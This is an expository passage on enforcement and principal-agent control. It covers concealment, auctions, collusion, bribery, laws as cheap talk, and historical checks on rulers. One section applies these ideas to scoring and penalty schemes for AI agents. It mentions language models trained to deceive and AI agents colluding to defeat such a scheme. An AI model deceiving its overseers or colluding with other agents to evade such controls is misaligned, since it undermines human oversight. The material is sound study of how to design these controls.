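The calculations so far assume that the agent's ability to hide an offence is fixed. In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, Malik (1990) lets offenders spend money to reduce their chance of being caught. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* summarises the model as one in which the chance of detection rises with the regulator's monitoring and falls with the offender's efforts to avoid it. *Optimal auditing* of the Becker kind raises fines to save on inspectors, but Malik concludes that the highest possible fine isn't necessarily best once offenders can spend money on avoidance.

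Suppose a firm would gain 170 from an offence, the chance of detection is 25 per cent and the fine is 400. The firm can halve the chance of detection by spending 60 on concealment. It expects to gain 70 if it offends openly and 60 if it conceals the offence, so it doesn't conceal it.

Now the regulator doubles the fine to 800. If the firm offended openly, it would lose 30 on average. If it conceals the offence, it still gains 170 − 60 − 100 = 10 on average, so it offends and hides it. The regulator detects half as many offences as before and collects the same amount in fines on average, while the firm wastes 60 on concealment. A fine above 880 would stop this firm, if it could pay that much.

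Heavier fines can make the offence worse. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) study cartels, in which firms agree to keep prices high. In their model, a higher fine leads the firms to spend more on avoiding detection. They are then less likely to be caught, and may overcharge customers more as a result. This happens only when there is a leniency programme, which reduces penalties for cartel members who confess.

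It is less certain how often real firms respond this way. Heyes (1994), in *Endogenous Inspectability*, reports extensive anecdotal evidence that firms in the United States and elsewhere have made their activities harder for environmental inspectors to examine. This evidence shows that concealment happens, but not how much of it higher fines cause. The problem is likely to be worst when the agent is technically superior, because it can hide more for the same money.

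### A reason to stop at the lesser offence

If every offence carries the maximum penalty, an agent that has decided to break the law has no reason to limit the damage. Stigler calls this missing incentive *marginal deterrence*. He gives the example of a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 and so might as well steal $5,000. Similarly, if the law punishes both minor assault and murder with death, it does not deter someone who commits an assault from going on to kill.

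Suppose a firm can commit a small offence that gains it 120 or a large one that gains it 190, but not both. The penalty for each is 400 and the chance of detection is 25 per cent, so the expected penalty is 100. The firm commits the large offence, because it nets 90 from that and only 20 from the small one. If the regulator cuts the penalty for the small offence to 100, the expected penalty for it falls to 25. The firm then nets 95 from the small offence and chooses it instead. The lower penalty reduces the harm this firm does, but any firm that could gain between 25 and 100 from the small offence used to comply and will now commit it.

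The regulator can avoid this problem if it can pursue large offences harder. With the penalty still at 400 for both, the firm would prefer the small offence if the chance of detecting the large one rose above 42.5 per cent. Stigler expects states to do this, and Becker's figures for seven American felonies fit that expectation, since the more serious crimes tended to have both higher conviction rates and longer prison terms. The regulator can't target large offences with a general patrol that is equally likely to come across either offence.

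Stigler also notes that mistaken convictions weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding. In the original example, with a gain of 100, a penalty of 400 and a 25 per cent chance of detection, suppose inspectors also wrongly penalise 5 per cent of compliant agents. Breaking the rule now adds only 20 percentage points to the chance of a penalty, or 80 on average, which is less than the gain of 100, so the agent breaks it. Raising the penalty to 500 would restore deterrence, but a compliant agent would then lose 25 on average. A regulator that doesn't fully understand the firm's work is likely to make such mistakes more often.

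## Using rivals and third parties to check a stronger party

A competitor usually understands a firm's work better than the regulator's inspectors do. A rule-setter that can't match one strong agent may therefore do better by bringing in a second and making each one's reward depend on the other. The people an agent harms can also help, since they notice things inspectors miss.

### One more bidder

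Suppose a seller owns an object that is worthless to her. A buyer's value for it is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and only the buyer knows it. If the seller sets a price p, the buyer accepts with probability 1 − p, so her expected revenue is p(1 − p). Her best price is 1/2, which earns her 1/4 on average.

Now suppose there are two such buyers, and the seller raises the price from zero until one drops out. She receives the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3. She doesn't need to know what values are likely or convince anyone that she would refuse a low offer.

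Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, prove that this holds much more generally. A plain auction with one extra bidder earns more on average than the best possible negotiation without that bidder. Suppose the seller used her best scheme on the original bidders and gave the object to the extra bidder for free if it didn't sell. She would earn the same as before, and the object would always change hands. And if bidders are alike and their values are independent and fairly regularly distributed, no scheme that always sells the object earns more than a plain auction with the same bidders.

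The extra bidder must be serious, meaning certain to value the object at least as much as the seller does. If the second buyer in the example is serious only with probability q, the auction earns q/3, which beats 1/4 only when q is above 3/4.

The same approach works for the regulator that buys from a firm whose unit cost is either 2 or 4. Suppose several firms with independent costs compete by promising the public a net benefit, raising their promises until only one firm is left. A low-cost firm can promise up to 32 and a high-cost firm up to 18. With two firms, the public gets 32 if both have low costs and 18 otherwise.

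| | Average net benefit to the public |
|---|---|
| **One firm, best single contract** | 18 |
| **One firm, best pair of contracts** | 20 |
| **Two firms, plain auction** | 21.5 |
| **One firm, cost known to the regulator** | 25 |
| **Three firms, plain auction** | 25 |

Bulow and Klemperer suggest that attracting new firms to an industry may matter more than regulating it in the best possible way. They later qualified their case for auctions, finding that auctions are inefficient when bids are expensive to prepare, and that a seller may then earn more by dealing with one bidder at a time.

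### Comparing firms that never compete

Two water companies can't sensibly lay pipes in the same street, but a regulator can still compare companies that serve different areas. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposes that the price a firm receives should depend on the costs of identical firms elsewhere.

Suppose two identical companies each spend 10 per household. Either can cut this by x if it invests x²/4. The best cut is 2, which costs 1 and so saves 1 overall. If the regulator sets each company's price equal to its own costs, neither gains anything by cutting them. If the price instead equals the other company's costs, including the investment, each company keeps whatever it saves and so cuts by 2. Both then have total costs of 9 and receive a price of 9, and the regulator doesn't need to find out how far costs could fall.

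Shleifer extends the scheme to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe. He notes that Medicare, the US health programme for older people, paid hospitals in a very similar way. A company could still fairly object if its costs were higher for a reason the regulator couldn't see, such as unusually corrosive soil.

### Betting on what a rival will report

Firms in the same industry often know something about each other. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) shows when a seller can use this knowledge to earn as much as it would if it knew every bidder's value.

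Return to the regulator and suppose that it buys from two firms, in separate regions, whose costs match three times out of four. As before, if it offers the contracts it would choose with full knowledge of their costs, a low-cost firm can earn 12 by claiming high costs. The regulator now attaches a bet to that claim. A firm that reports high costs receives 6 if the other firm also reports high costs, and pays 18 if the other reports low costs. If the other firm is honest, the bet is worth:

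honest high-cost firm: 3/4 × 6 − 1/4 × 18 = 0

low-cost firm that lies: 1/4 × 6 − 3/4 × 18 = −12

The expected loss on the bet cancels the gain from lying. The regulator nets 25 on average from each firm, the same as if it knew their costs, and the firms earn no information rent.

The result is hard to use in practice. If the firms' costs matched only 55 per cent of the time, the regulator would have to pay 54 and charge 66 for the same effect. A firm may not have 66 to lose, or may dislike the gamble. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) cites earlier work by Robert showing that full extraction fails if bidders have limited liability or dislike risk. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) focuses on the link between what agents believe about others and what they want. If a low-cost firm and a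 high-cost firm had the same beliefs about their rival, they would value every bet equally, and the regulator could not use a bet to tell them apart.

### Designs for several AI agents

Bergemann and colleagues argue that some of these obstacles are smaller for AI agents, because a designer can increase an agent's rewards without spending money. In their example, two agents each receive a private signal, H or L. Half the time a certain action is right, and both agents receive H. The rest of the time it is wrong, and one agent, picked at random, receives L. The human wants both agents to take the action only when it is right, but each agent always prefers to take it.

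An agent with signal H thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other agent has H, while an agent with signal L is certain that the other has H. The designer scores each agent on how well the beliefs that go with its reported signal predict the other agent's report.

| | Other agent reports H | Other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports H** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Agent reports L** | 1 | −1 |

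If the other agent is honest, an agent with H expects a payoff of 5/9 from telling the truth and 1/3 from lying. An agent with L gets 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from lying. The designer then tells both agents what to do, adds a reward that cancels their preference for the action, and bans everything else, so the human gets the right action every time.

This works for any number of signals and any feasible instructions, provided that agents with different private information also have different beliefs about the others. The designer must also know those beliefs and be able to make the rewards as large as necessary. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments by Qiu and colleagues (2026) in which the designer lacks this knowledge and instead uses an expert model to predict one agent's answer from another's. Training on the scores restored most of the accuracy that language models had lost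 when trained to deceive. It worked better when the models under test were larger relative to the expert, which is encouraging for a weak rule-setter.

In another of their examples, two agents both know the right action, θ, but have opposite biases that the human can't see. Suppose one prefers θ + 0.3 and the other θ − 0.3. Left alone, each does what it prefers. If the designer charges each of them 4.5 times the square of the difference between their actions, they choose θ + 0.03 and θ − 0.03. The human's total loss falls from 0.18 to 0.0018, and a larger charge would reduce it further.

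The charge works because the biases are equal and opposite. If both agents wanted θ + 0.3, they would both choose it and pay nothing. Bergemann and colleagues handle less symmetrical cases with a more complicated schedule, in which the size of the disagreement reveals both biases. Their method requires the designer to know exactly how one agent's bias depends on the other's, and they leave open what to do when the two biases can vary independently.

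### Complaints from the people affected

Some third parties need no reward, because they already want the agent to obey. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz made this argument about the US Congress in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). They argued that critics who accused Congress of neglecting its duty to supervise government agencies were looking only for "police patrols", in which legislators examine a sample of an agency's work themselves. They argued that Congress prefers "fire alarms", in which it gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine an agency's decisions and challenge them before the agency, the courts or Congress itself, and steps in when someone complains.

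Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a year and breaks the law in 20 of them. A committee that reviews 50 decisions at random will find one violation on average. If the people affected complain about half of the violations and about 30 lawful decisions as well, the committee has only 40 cases to review and finds ten violations. The committee must be able to tell a good complaint from a bad one, but it doesn't need to be cleverer than the agency.

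Alarms work badly when people don't know something has harmed them, or when the harm to each is too small to be worth a complaint. A factory's neighbours will report a bad smell, but they may not notice a slow rise in a chemical they can't taste. Well-organised industries may also complain more effectively than the public, and so pull an agency towards their interests.

### Why advocates search harder

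A rule-setter can also hire people to argue opposing sides. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explain in *Advocates* (1999) why this can produce more evidence than one neutral investigator would. Suppose a government can loosen a pollution limit, tighten it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for loosening, for tightening, for both or for neither. If both kinds turn up, they cancel out and the limit stays the same. The government can base an investigator's pay only on its final decision.

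Suppose a search for either kind of evidence costs 6 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The government can't pay a neutral investigator a fixed fee, because the investigator could do nothing and report that the searches failed. It has to pay only when the limit changes. But an investigator who has found one piece of evidence then doesn't want to find the other, which would cancel the first and lose the payment. The second search raises the chance of a change only from 40 to 48 per cent, so the payment must be at least 6/0.08 = 75 to make that search worthwhile. The investigator then earns 36 on average for work that costs 12.

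Two advocates cost less than one neutral investigator. Each searches for evidence for one side and is paid only if the decision favours that side, which happens 24 per cent of the time. Each search costs 6, so a payment of 6/0.24 = 25 is enough, and the two advocates together earn 12 on average, which equals the cost of their work. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no payment based on the decision would make the neutral investigator do both searches.

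Advocates will hide any evidence they find against their own side, so the government has to rely on the opponent to uncover it. A rule-setter that could pay directly for each piece of evidence would have less need for advocates.

### When rivals cooperate

All of these methods can fail if the agents collude. If two firms agree that only one will bid, the plain auction for the regulator's contract yields nothing, whereas the pair of contracts offered to a single firm still nets 20. If the water companies both cut their costs but falsely report costs of 10, each pockets 1. A company's report affects only the other's price, so neither has a reason to break the deal. Chong and Huet (2006) find in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* that such collusion is harder to sustain if the regulator rewards the firm that tells the truth.

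The bets between firms are even more vulnerable to collusion. If both firms have low costs and both claim high costs, each earns 12 on the contract and wins 6 on the bet. They don't have to arrange this, because a firm that expects the other always to claim high costs does best by claiming them too. Always claiming high costs is therefore a second equilibrium. In the example with two AI agents, each would score 7/9 if both always reported H, compared with an average of 2/3 if both were honest. But an agent could score 1 by breaking the agreement and reporting L, so the agreement would need some way to punish cheating.

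Repeated dealings provide one. Suppose N firms share an industry's profits equally. A firm that undercuts the rest takes the whole profit once, after which the others compete and nobody earns anything. If p is the chance that the firms will meet again after each encounter, loyalty pays when

(1/N) × 1/(1 − p) ≥ 1, so p ≥ 1 − 1/N

Two firms can sustain the deal if they are at least 50 per cent likely to meet again, but ten firms need 90 per cent.

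### Signals in the spectrum auctions

Between August 1996 and January 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned 1,479 licences for mobile phone services in 493 local markets. Bidding stayed open on every licence until nobody raised a bid on any of them, and everyone could see who had bid what. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, examined all 23,157 bids for signs of collusion.

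The phone companies USWest and McLeod were both bidding for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. McLeod had long held the top bid in Waterloo, Iowa, at $287,000. USWest then bid $313,378 there, using the last three digits to signal to McLeod that the bid was about Rochester. McLeod had to pay $58,000 more than its earlier bid to retake Waterloo. After McLeod bid once more for Rochester, USWest bid $62,378 in another of McLeod's markets, and McLeod gave up on Rochester.

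Bidders could also warn off a rival without using a code. After NextWave outbid NorthCoast in Canton, Ohio, NorthCoast bid $1,339,011 for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which NextWave had held for more than 100 rounds. NextWave retook Harrisburg with a bid $256,000 above its previous one, and NorthCoast won Canton.

Cramton and Schwartz found 37 such episodes, of which 19 succeeded. Six of the 153 bidders used the tactics regularly. They won 476 licences, covering about 40 per cent of the spectrum by population. On the two blocks of licences open to large companies, these six paid an average of $2.52 per resident, while other bidders paid $4.34. Adjusting for differences between markets and for the unusually high prices Sprint paid changes these averages to about $3.06 and $4.41. On the third block, which the FCC had reserved for small firms and where competition was stronger, the two groups'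 unadjusted prices were almost the same.

The direct cost of this signalling looks much smaller. Cramton and Schwartz compared the prices of licences that bidders won by signalling with those of similar licences, and estimated a loss of $12 million to $18 million in an auction that raised over $2 billion. They caution that the true loss may be larger, because bidders signal where a licence is hotly contested and therefore expensive, and because a threat that works may keep prices low without anyone carrying it out. They also call their evidence circumstantial, and the six bidders may have paid less for other reasons.

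The bidders may have been able to keep prices low without a secret agreement. Suppose two companies compete for two identical licences, which are worth 60 each to one company and 80 each to the other. If both try to win both licences, the price rises to 60 per licence, and the stronger company wins both and gains 40 in total. If each settles for one licence at the start, the price stays at zero and they gain 60 and 80. An auction with hundreds of rounds gives them time to discover this and to punish anyone who bids for more.

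In 1998 the Department of Justice sued three bidders, Mercury, Omnipoint and 21st Century, alleging that they had used coded bids to reach agreements that cost the government money in Indianapolis, Toledo and Lubbock. The companies settled without admitting or denying guilt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Wireless Firms Settle Bid-Rigging Suits*. The FCC had fined Mercury $650,000, or $50,000 per signal, RCR Wireless reported in *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine From FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*. The agency later overturned that ruling because its rules hadn't clearly forbidden the signals, according to RCR Wireless.

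The FCC also made bidders choose from fixed increments instead of typing in their own amounts. This removed the coded digits, but bidders could still retaliate as NorthCoast had. Cramton and Schwartz consider more competition an effective safeguard and suggest that the FCC could have extended its help for small bidders to the other two blocks.

### Rewarding the first to confess

A rule-setter can try to turn the members of a cartel against each other with a leniency programme, under which the first member to confess escapes punishment while the others are still punished. Borrell, Jiménez and Ordóñez-de-Haro (2019) count as many as 53 jurisdictions that adopted such programmes over about 25 years.

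Suppose two firms in a cartel each face a fine of 100 and have a 20 per cent chance of being caught if both stay silent. The cartel's future profits are worth 40 to each firm, and a confession by either ends them. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first. Let r be the probability that the other firm confesses. The expected costs are:

staying silent: 140r + 20(1 − r) = 20 + 120r

confessing: 40 + 50r

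A firm that trusts its partner completely stays silent, because 20 is less than 40. A firm confesses once r exceeds 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The authority therefore only has to make each firm doubt the other, without proving that it can find the cartel.

*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) used every US cartel indictment and information report over 20 years to test whether leniency exposes and deters cartels. The Department of Justice strengthened its leniency programme in 1993. If the stronger programme helped to expose cartels, discoveries should have jumped when it began. If it also deterred new ones, discoveries should later have fallen below their old level. Miller's statistical tests were consistent with both effects.

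The main difficulty with such evidence is that cartels hide. Harrington and Chang (2009) point out in *Birth and Death of Cartels* that researchers see only discovered cartels, so a fall in discoveries could mean that fewer cartels exist or that the remaining ones are better hidden. Surviving cartels may also overcharge more, as in the model by Jensen and colleagues.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden cartels, because the researchers see every agreement. In an experiment by Le Coq, Spagnolo and colleagues, a high fine combined with leniency strongly deterred collusion even when the authority had no chance of detecting it unaided. Likewise, in the example above, a firm with no chance of being detected confesses only if r exceeds 44 per cent when the fine is 100, but confesses if r exceeds about 7 per cent when the fine is 1,000. Without leniency, the chance of detection mattered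 more in the experiment, and low fines could even help a cartel, because members used them to punish partners who broke the agreement.

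## The view that rules are only as strong as their enforcers

An inspector who finds that a factory has no filter can report the owner or take money to keep quiet. People like this inspector administer every fine, deposit and reward, and Hurwicz (2007) asked in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, what makes them do their jobs. The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put a wife under guard because nobody could trust the guards. Hurwicz thought the newspapers contained enough evidence to refute the claim, made by a character in Plato's *Republic*, that it is absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

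A mechanism's rules allow certain moves, which Hurwicz calls legal strategies. People can also make illegal moves, and his "true game" includes both. Hurwicz objects when economists call an equilibrium self-enforcing because no player gains by departing from it alone, since they have compared only the legal moves. Under the regulator's pair of contracts for a firm with secret costs, a low-cost firm's best legal move is to choose the larger contract, which pays 24 for 8 units. It would do better by delivering 5 units while an official signs for 8.

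Someone therefore has to watch the official, someone else has to watch that person, and so on. No society has an infinite supply of guardians, so enforcement looks impossible.

Hurwicz offers several ways to end this regress. Some punishments need no guardian, such as spikes that puncture the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some officials are honest because they believe in the rules, and can discipline those below them. Voters can remove a corrupt official, and ambitious officials may expose corruption to advance their careers. He also imagines three guards in a circle, each watching the next.

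The circle works only if being watched makes a guard honest, which is the point in question. The three guards could also divide the treasure among themselves. Hurwicz relies on what he calls casual empiricism, and cites Prohibition as a law the authorities never effectively enforced. He shows that the regress can end but doesn't establish how often it does.

### What it costs to keep an inspector honest

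Jean Tirole analysed the first step of the regress in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). A principal hires a supervisor to watch an agent, and the agent can pay the supervisor to hide evidence. The supervisor can't forge evidence, so the principal can prevent bribery by paying for any evidence the supervisor hands over, as long as the payment is at least as attractive as the largest bribe the agent would offer.

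The regulator buys from a firm whose unit cost is equally likely to be 2 or 4. Suppose it employs an inspector who, when costs are low, finds proof of this half the time. If the inspector finds proof, the regulator can pay the firm just enough to cover its costs. Otherwise, it has to leave a low-cost firm a rent of 2 for every unit in the smaller contract. That rent is also the most the firm would pay the inspector to hide the proof.

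| Inspector | Units in the smaller contract | Reward for proof | Regulator's average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 4 | – | 20 |
| **Honest** | 5 | 0 | 22.25 |
| **Values bribes in full** | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| **Values bribes at half** | 4.5 | 4.5 | 21.06 |

If a bribe is worth its full amount to the inspector, the reward costs the regulator everything the proof saves, so having an inspector brings no benefit. But people have to disguise bribes and risk prison, so a bribe is usually worth less. If half its value is lost, the regulator gets a little under half the benefit of an honest inspector. The regulator also buys 4.5 units from a high-cost firm, instead of the 5 it would buy with an honest inspector, because buying less leaves a low-cost firm with less to gain from hiding its low costs.

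The regulator could recover the cost of the reward by cutting the inspector's basic salary, but only if the inspector can live on very little in years when no proof turns up.

Bribery also weakens fines. In the earlier example, a firm would gain 100 from an offence and faced a 25 per cent chance of a 400 fine. If the inspector settles for a bribe of 200, the firm's expected penalty falls to 50, which is less than its gain, so it offends. Paying inspectors for each offence they report makes them harder to bribe but gives them a reason to invent offences. An inspector who can fabricate evidence may demand 200 from every firm, whether or not it has offended, and then a firm gains nothing by obeying.

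A single bribe is risky for both sides, since the inspector might take the money and report the firm anyway. Such deals become safer when the two sides have known each other for a long time, and the bribe no longer has to be cash. A firm can offer an official a job later, or make the official's working life easier. When this arrangement lasts and an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, economists call it *regulatory capture*. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors.

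In a 2018 study, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. This is consistent with examiners courting future employers, although some may have joined firms whose work they already admired. Rotating officials regularly makes such relationships harder to build, but the agency also loses some of the expertise it needs to deal with a better-informed firm.

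### What a law can change

In 1970 a driver on a German autobahn with no speed limit might have driven at 120 kilometres an hour. In 1973, during the oil crisis, Germany introduced a limit of 100, and the same driver slowed down. In *The Republic of Beliefs*, Basu (2018) asks why a law that was only ink on paper had this effect. The new fine for speeding does not explain it by itself, because the police could have stopped drivers and demanded money before the law existed, and could have ignored speeding afterwards.

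Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, make the argument more formally. They imagine a "Game of Life" that includes everyone and every action anyone could physically take. A law against theft doesn't make stealing physically impossible or a jailer any stronger. If people care only about physical outcomes and the law gives them no new information about the world, passing it doesn't change the set of equilibria.

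On this view, a law is *cheap talk*, a statement that does not by itself change anyone's payoffs or bind anyone. It works by leading people to expect one equilibrium instead of another. If taxpayers, judges and prison guards all behaved as if there were a 12.27 per cent income tax, people who refused to pay would go to jail even if no legislature had passed the tax.

In one example, speeding saves a driver 1 unit of inconvenience but carries an expected penalty of 2x, where x is the share of drivers who obey the limit. The penalty rises with x because speeders are easier to catch when there are few of them. Each driver does best by obeying if more than half of drivers obey, and by speeding if fewer than half do. Everyone obeying and everyone speeding are therefore both equilibria with the same police force and fines. Announcing a limit can move drivers from one equilibrium to the other, provided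 they expect each other to take notice.

Basu makes the enforcer's part explicit. Two players each get 7 if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 8 and the other gets 1. A fine of 2 for cheating would make cooperation the better choice for each player, whatever the other did. Basu then adds a third player, in effect the official who would have to impose the fine:

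| | Official's payoff from fining | Official's payoff from not fining |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 1 | 0 |
| **Anyone cheats** | 1 | 2 |

Without randomising, the game has two equilibria. In one, both players cooperate and the official is set to fine anyone who cheats. In the other, both cheat and the official does nothing. The cooperative equilibrium holds only because the official decides without seeing what the players have done. An official who waited would let every cheat off, since the official's payoff is 2 for doing nothing and 1 for fining, and players who knew this would cheat. To make the threat credible, someone would have to penalise the official for letting cheats off, which is Hurwicz's regress again.

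People sometimes ignore laws or follow laws that aren't in force. Connecticut banned the sale and use of contraceptives for many years while shops sold them openly. The US constitution forbade taking people's property without due process, yet during the Second World War the government imprisoned Japanese Americans and took their property, and the Supreme Court allowed it. California courts went on applying Mexican law long after the United States had taken the territory. The law behind India's subsidised food system worked only in part. Basu's figures show that 54 per cent of the grain failed to reach its intended recipients in 2004–5, and 44 per cent three years later.

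Under this theory, even a rule-setter with no force can choose among several possible equilibria by announcing one, as long as everyone expects the others to follow the announcement. Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, traces the foundations of political institutions to this kind of selection and suggests that shared ideas of justice can determine which equilibrium is selected.

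But a rule-setter can also lose its authority by using it too often. In a second version of the driving example, some drivers are reckless and always speed, and the prudent drivers don't know how many reckless ones there are. On their own, the prudent drivers are too pessimistic about that number to obey a limit. A court that knows the number can help by announcing a limit only when reckless drivers are few. If the court values safety highly enough, however, it will want to announce a limit every time. Prudent drivers then learn nothing from the announcement and go back to speeding. Mailath and Postlewaite, in *Sources of authority*, study the same tension between giving good instructions and giving instructions that people will follow.

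Mailath and colleagues concede that their result fails if the law itself changes what people want. For example, someone may feel guilty about breaking a law even if nobody would ever find out. They think this happens to some extent but leave it out of the model. This matters for control because an agent that feels bound by a rule does not need anyone to enforce it.

Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021), in *Republic of Beliefs*, tested Basu's idea by manipulating what participants in an experiment believed about the legal environment. They conclude that an anti-corruption law is not enough by itself, especially where enforcement is incomplete. Outside the laboratory, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) report in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that some twenty years of attempts to establish the rule of law in poorer and transition countries had mostly failed. They blame part of the confusion surrounding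 these attempts on social scientists who equate law with a stable government that can enforce its rules.

### Buying back what the law took away

A law can also fail because the people it weakens find other ways to get what they want. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, distinguish *de jure* power, which political institutions assign, from *de facto* power, which a group acquires by its own efforts, for instance through money or force. When a reform takes de jure power away from an elite, the elite has a reason to invest more in de facto power.

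Suppose landowners get their way as long as their total power exceeds the citizens' by 10, and they can buy power at a constant price through lobbying, bribes and hired thugs. A reform gives citizens the vote, which adds 15 to their power. If controlling policy is still worth the price, the landowners buy 15 more units. This leaves them poorer, but policy doesn't change. Acemoglu and Robinson call one such outcome captured democracy, in which democracy survives but chooses economic institutions that favour the elite. Something similar happened in the American South after the Civil War, where freed slaves gained the vote and white elites took back control through violence, poll taxes and literacy tests.

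The landowners can't always afford the extra 15 units. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the offset is complete under some conditions and only partial under others. A reform that makes de facto power more expensive, for example by prosecuting the thugs, will do more than one that only extends the vote.

### How weak groups can restrain a ruler

Many weak parties may be able to restrain a strong one if they act together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the protection of citizens' rights as a coordination problem among the citizens. In an example with invented numbers, a ruler governs two groups, A and B, each with 8 a year. The ruler can seize 3 from one group unless both groups resist. Each group that resists loses 1. The table gives A's payoff and then B's when the ruler tries to seize from A.

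| | B stays out | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives in** | 5, 8 | 5, 7 |
| **A resists** | 4, 8 | 7, 7 |

B does better by staying out, whatever A does, so A gives in. The ruler then seizes, because it gets 4 after a seizure and only 1 in a quiet year. If the ruler expected both groups to resist a seizure, it would leave them alone, because their resistance would remove it from power and it would get 0.

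Repetition can change B's mind. Suppose that if B ever stays out, the groups stop helping each other, and the ruler seizes 3 every year from a group chosen at random. B then loses 1.5 a year on average. If p is the chance that the game continues for another year, B helps A when

1 ≤ 1.5 × p/(1 − p), so p ≥ 0.4

If B is sure that the ruler will only ever plunder A, B never helps A, however long the game lasts. The ruler can also discourage B from helping by sharing the loot. If whichever group the ruler spares gets 1 of the 3, staying out becomes more attractive and a breakdown hurts less, so B now helps only if p is at least two-thirds.

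The groups must also agree on what counts as a violation. If A thinks a new tax is a violation and B thinks it is normal, A will resist alone and lose. A written constitution has no force of its own, but it helps because both groups can use it to judge when to act.

Roger Myerson explained in 2008 that a ruler might want to be subject to this kind of restraint because it helps him raise an army. A leader fighting for a throne needs captains, and can pay them only after winning. Suppose ten captains each bear a cost of 5 to fight, and the leader promises each of them 8 afterwards. If the captains never meet, the leader is an absolute ruler who can cheat them one at a time without alarming the rest. They foresee this and won't fight. If they meet regularly at a court, cheating one warns them all, and they will abandon the leader when the next rival appears. Cheating all ten would save him only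 80, so if the throne is worth 200, his promise is credible and they will fight.

### England after 1688

Weingast's game fits the fall of James II quite well. The Whigs and Tories had disagreed over the limits of royal power, and when Charles II moved against the Whigs in the early 1680s, most Tories supported him. James then attacked the Tories' interests too. Leading members of both parties invited William of Orange to invade in 1688, and part of James's army deserted. The Bill of Rights of 1689 set out which royal acts were violations.

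Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the settlement after England's 1688 revolution made the Crown's promises believable. Earlier kings had forced people to lend and repaid them late or not at all. Parliament now controlled taxation and had shown that it could replace a king. Although the Crown had less power, it could borrow far more. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

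Gregory Clark (1996) found no sign of a change around 1688 in private returns on land and similar assets, which suggests property was already fairly secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) showed that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after the settlement, and rose and fell with wars. David Stasavage argued that lenders' confidence depended on which party was in power, and was greater under the Whigs, whose supporters included many of the lenders.

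Stasavage's argument weakens a simple constitutional explanation but fits the view that enforcers matter most. The written limits on the Crown were the same under either party, but the people in a position to enforce them did not always stand to lose money if the government defaulted.

### Merchants and the rulers who protected them

A medieval merchant who brought goods to a foreign city depended on the ruler not to seize them. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast studied this problem in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (1994). The ruler wanted the taxes that trade brought in, but when trade was heavy, losing one merchant made almost no difference to his revenue.

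Suppose 100 merchants together bring the ruler 200 a year, but losing any one of them would cost the ruler only 0.1 a year. The ruler values a steady income at ten times its yearly amount, and can seize goods worth 5 from each merchant. If the ruler robs one merchant and only that merchant leaves, the ruler gains 5 and loses 1. If all 100 leave, the ruler loses 2,000, far more than the 500 it could gain by robbing everyone. A boycott by all the merchants is therefore enough to protect each of them.

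A boycott is hard to maintain because once most merchants have left, prices in the city rise and the ruler can offer generous terms to anyone who comes back. Greif and colleagues argue that guilds solved this by punishing members who broke the boycott. German merchants moved their trade from Bruges to nearby Aardenburg in 1280 and returned two years later after winning better treatment.

Such episodes show that merchants could organise an effective boycott, but not that this was the main purpose of guilds. Sheilagh Ogilvie argues that guilds mainly used their power to exclude competitors and keep prices high. Both may be true, since boycotts and cartels require the same discipline among members.

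### Armies

An army can disobey without seizing power. Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) studies the United States, where the disobedience is mild. Officers who dislike a policy may stall, leak plans or exaggerate what an operation would cost. Feaver argues that they do this more when they don't expect to be punished, and that this is why civilians had more trouble with them in the 1990s, under a president with little standing among soldiers.

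Penalties work in Feaver's case because generals leave when the president dismisses them. Their subordinates could refuse to accept a successor, but they don't because each expects the others to obey the new commander. This is authority in Mailath and colleagues' sense, and it can break down quickly.

Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana for *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that officers facing a coup mostly try to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore rush to seize the radio station and announce that they have won. A government can use the same method. In February 1981, Spanish Civil Guards held the lower house of parliament at gunpoint and a general put tanks on the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos telephoned the regional commanders and then appeared on television in uniform to support the constitution. After the broadcast, each commander knew what the others had heard,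 and the coup collapsed within a day even though the government had gained no soldiers from the broadcast.

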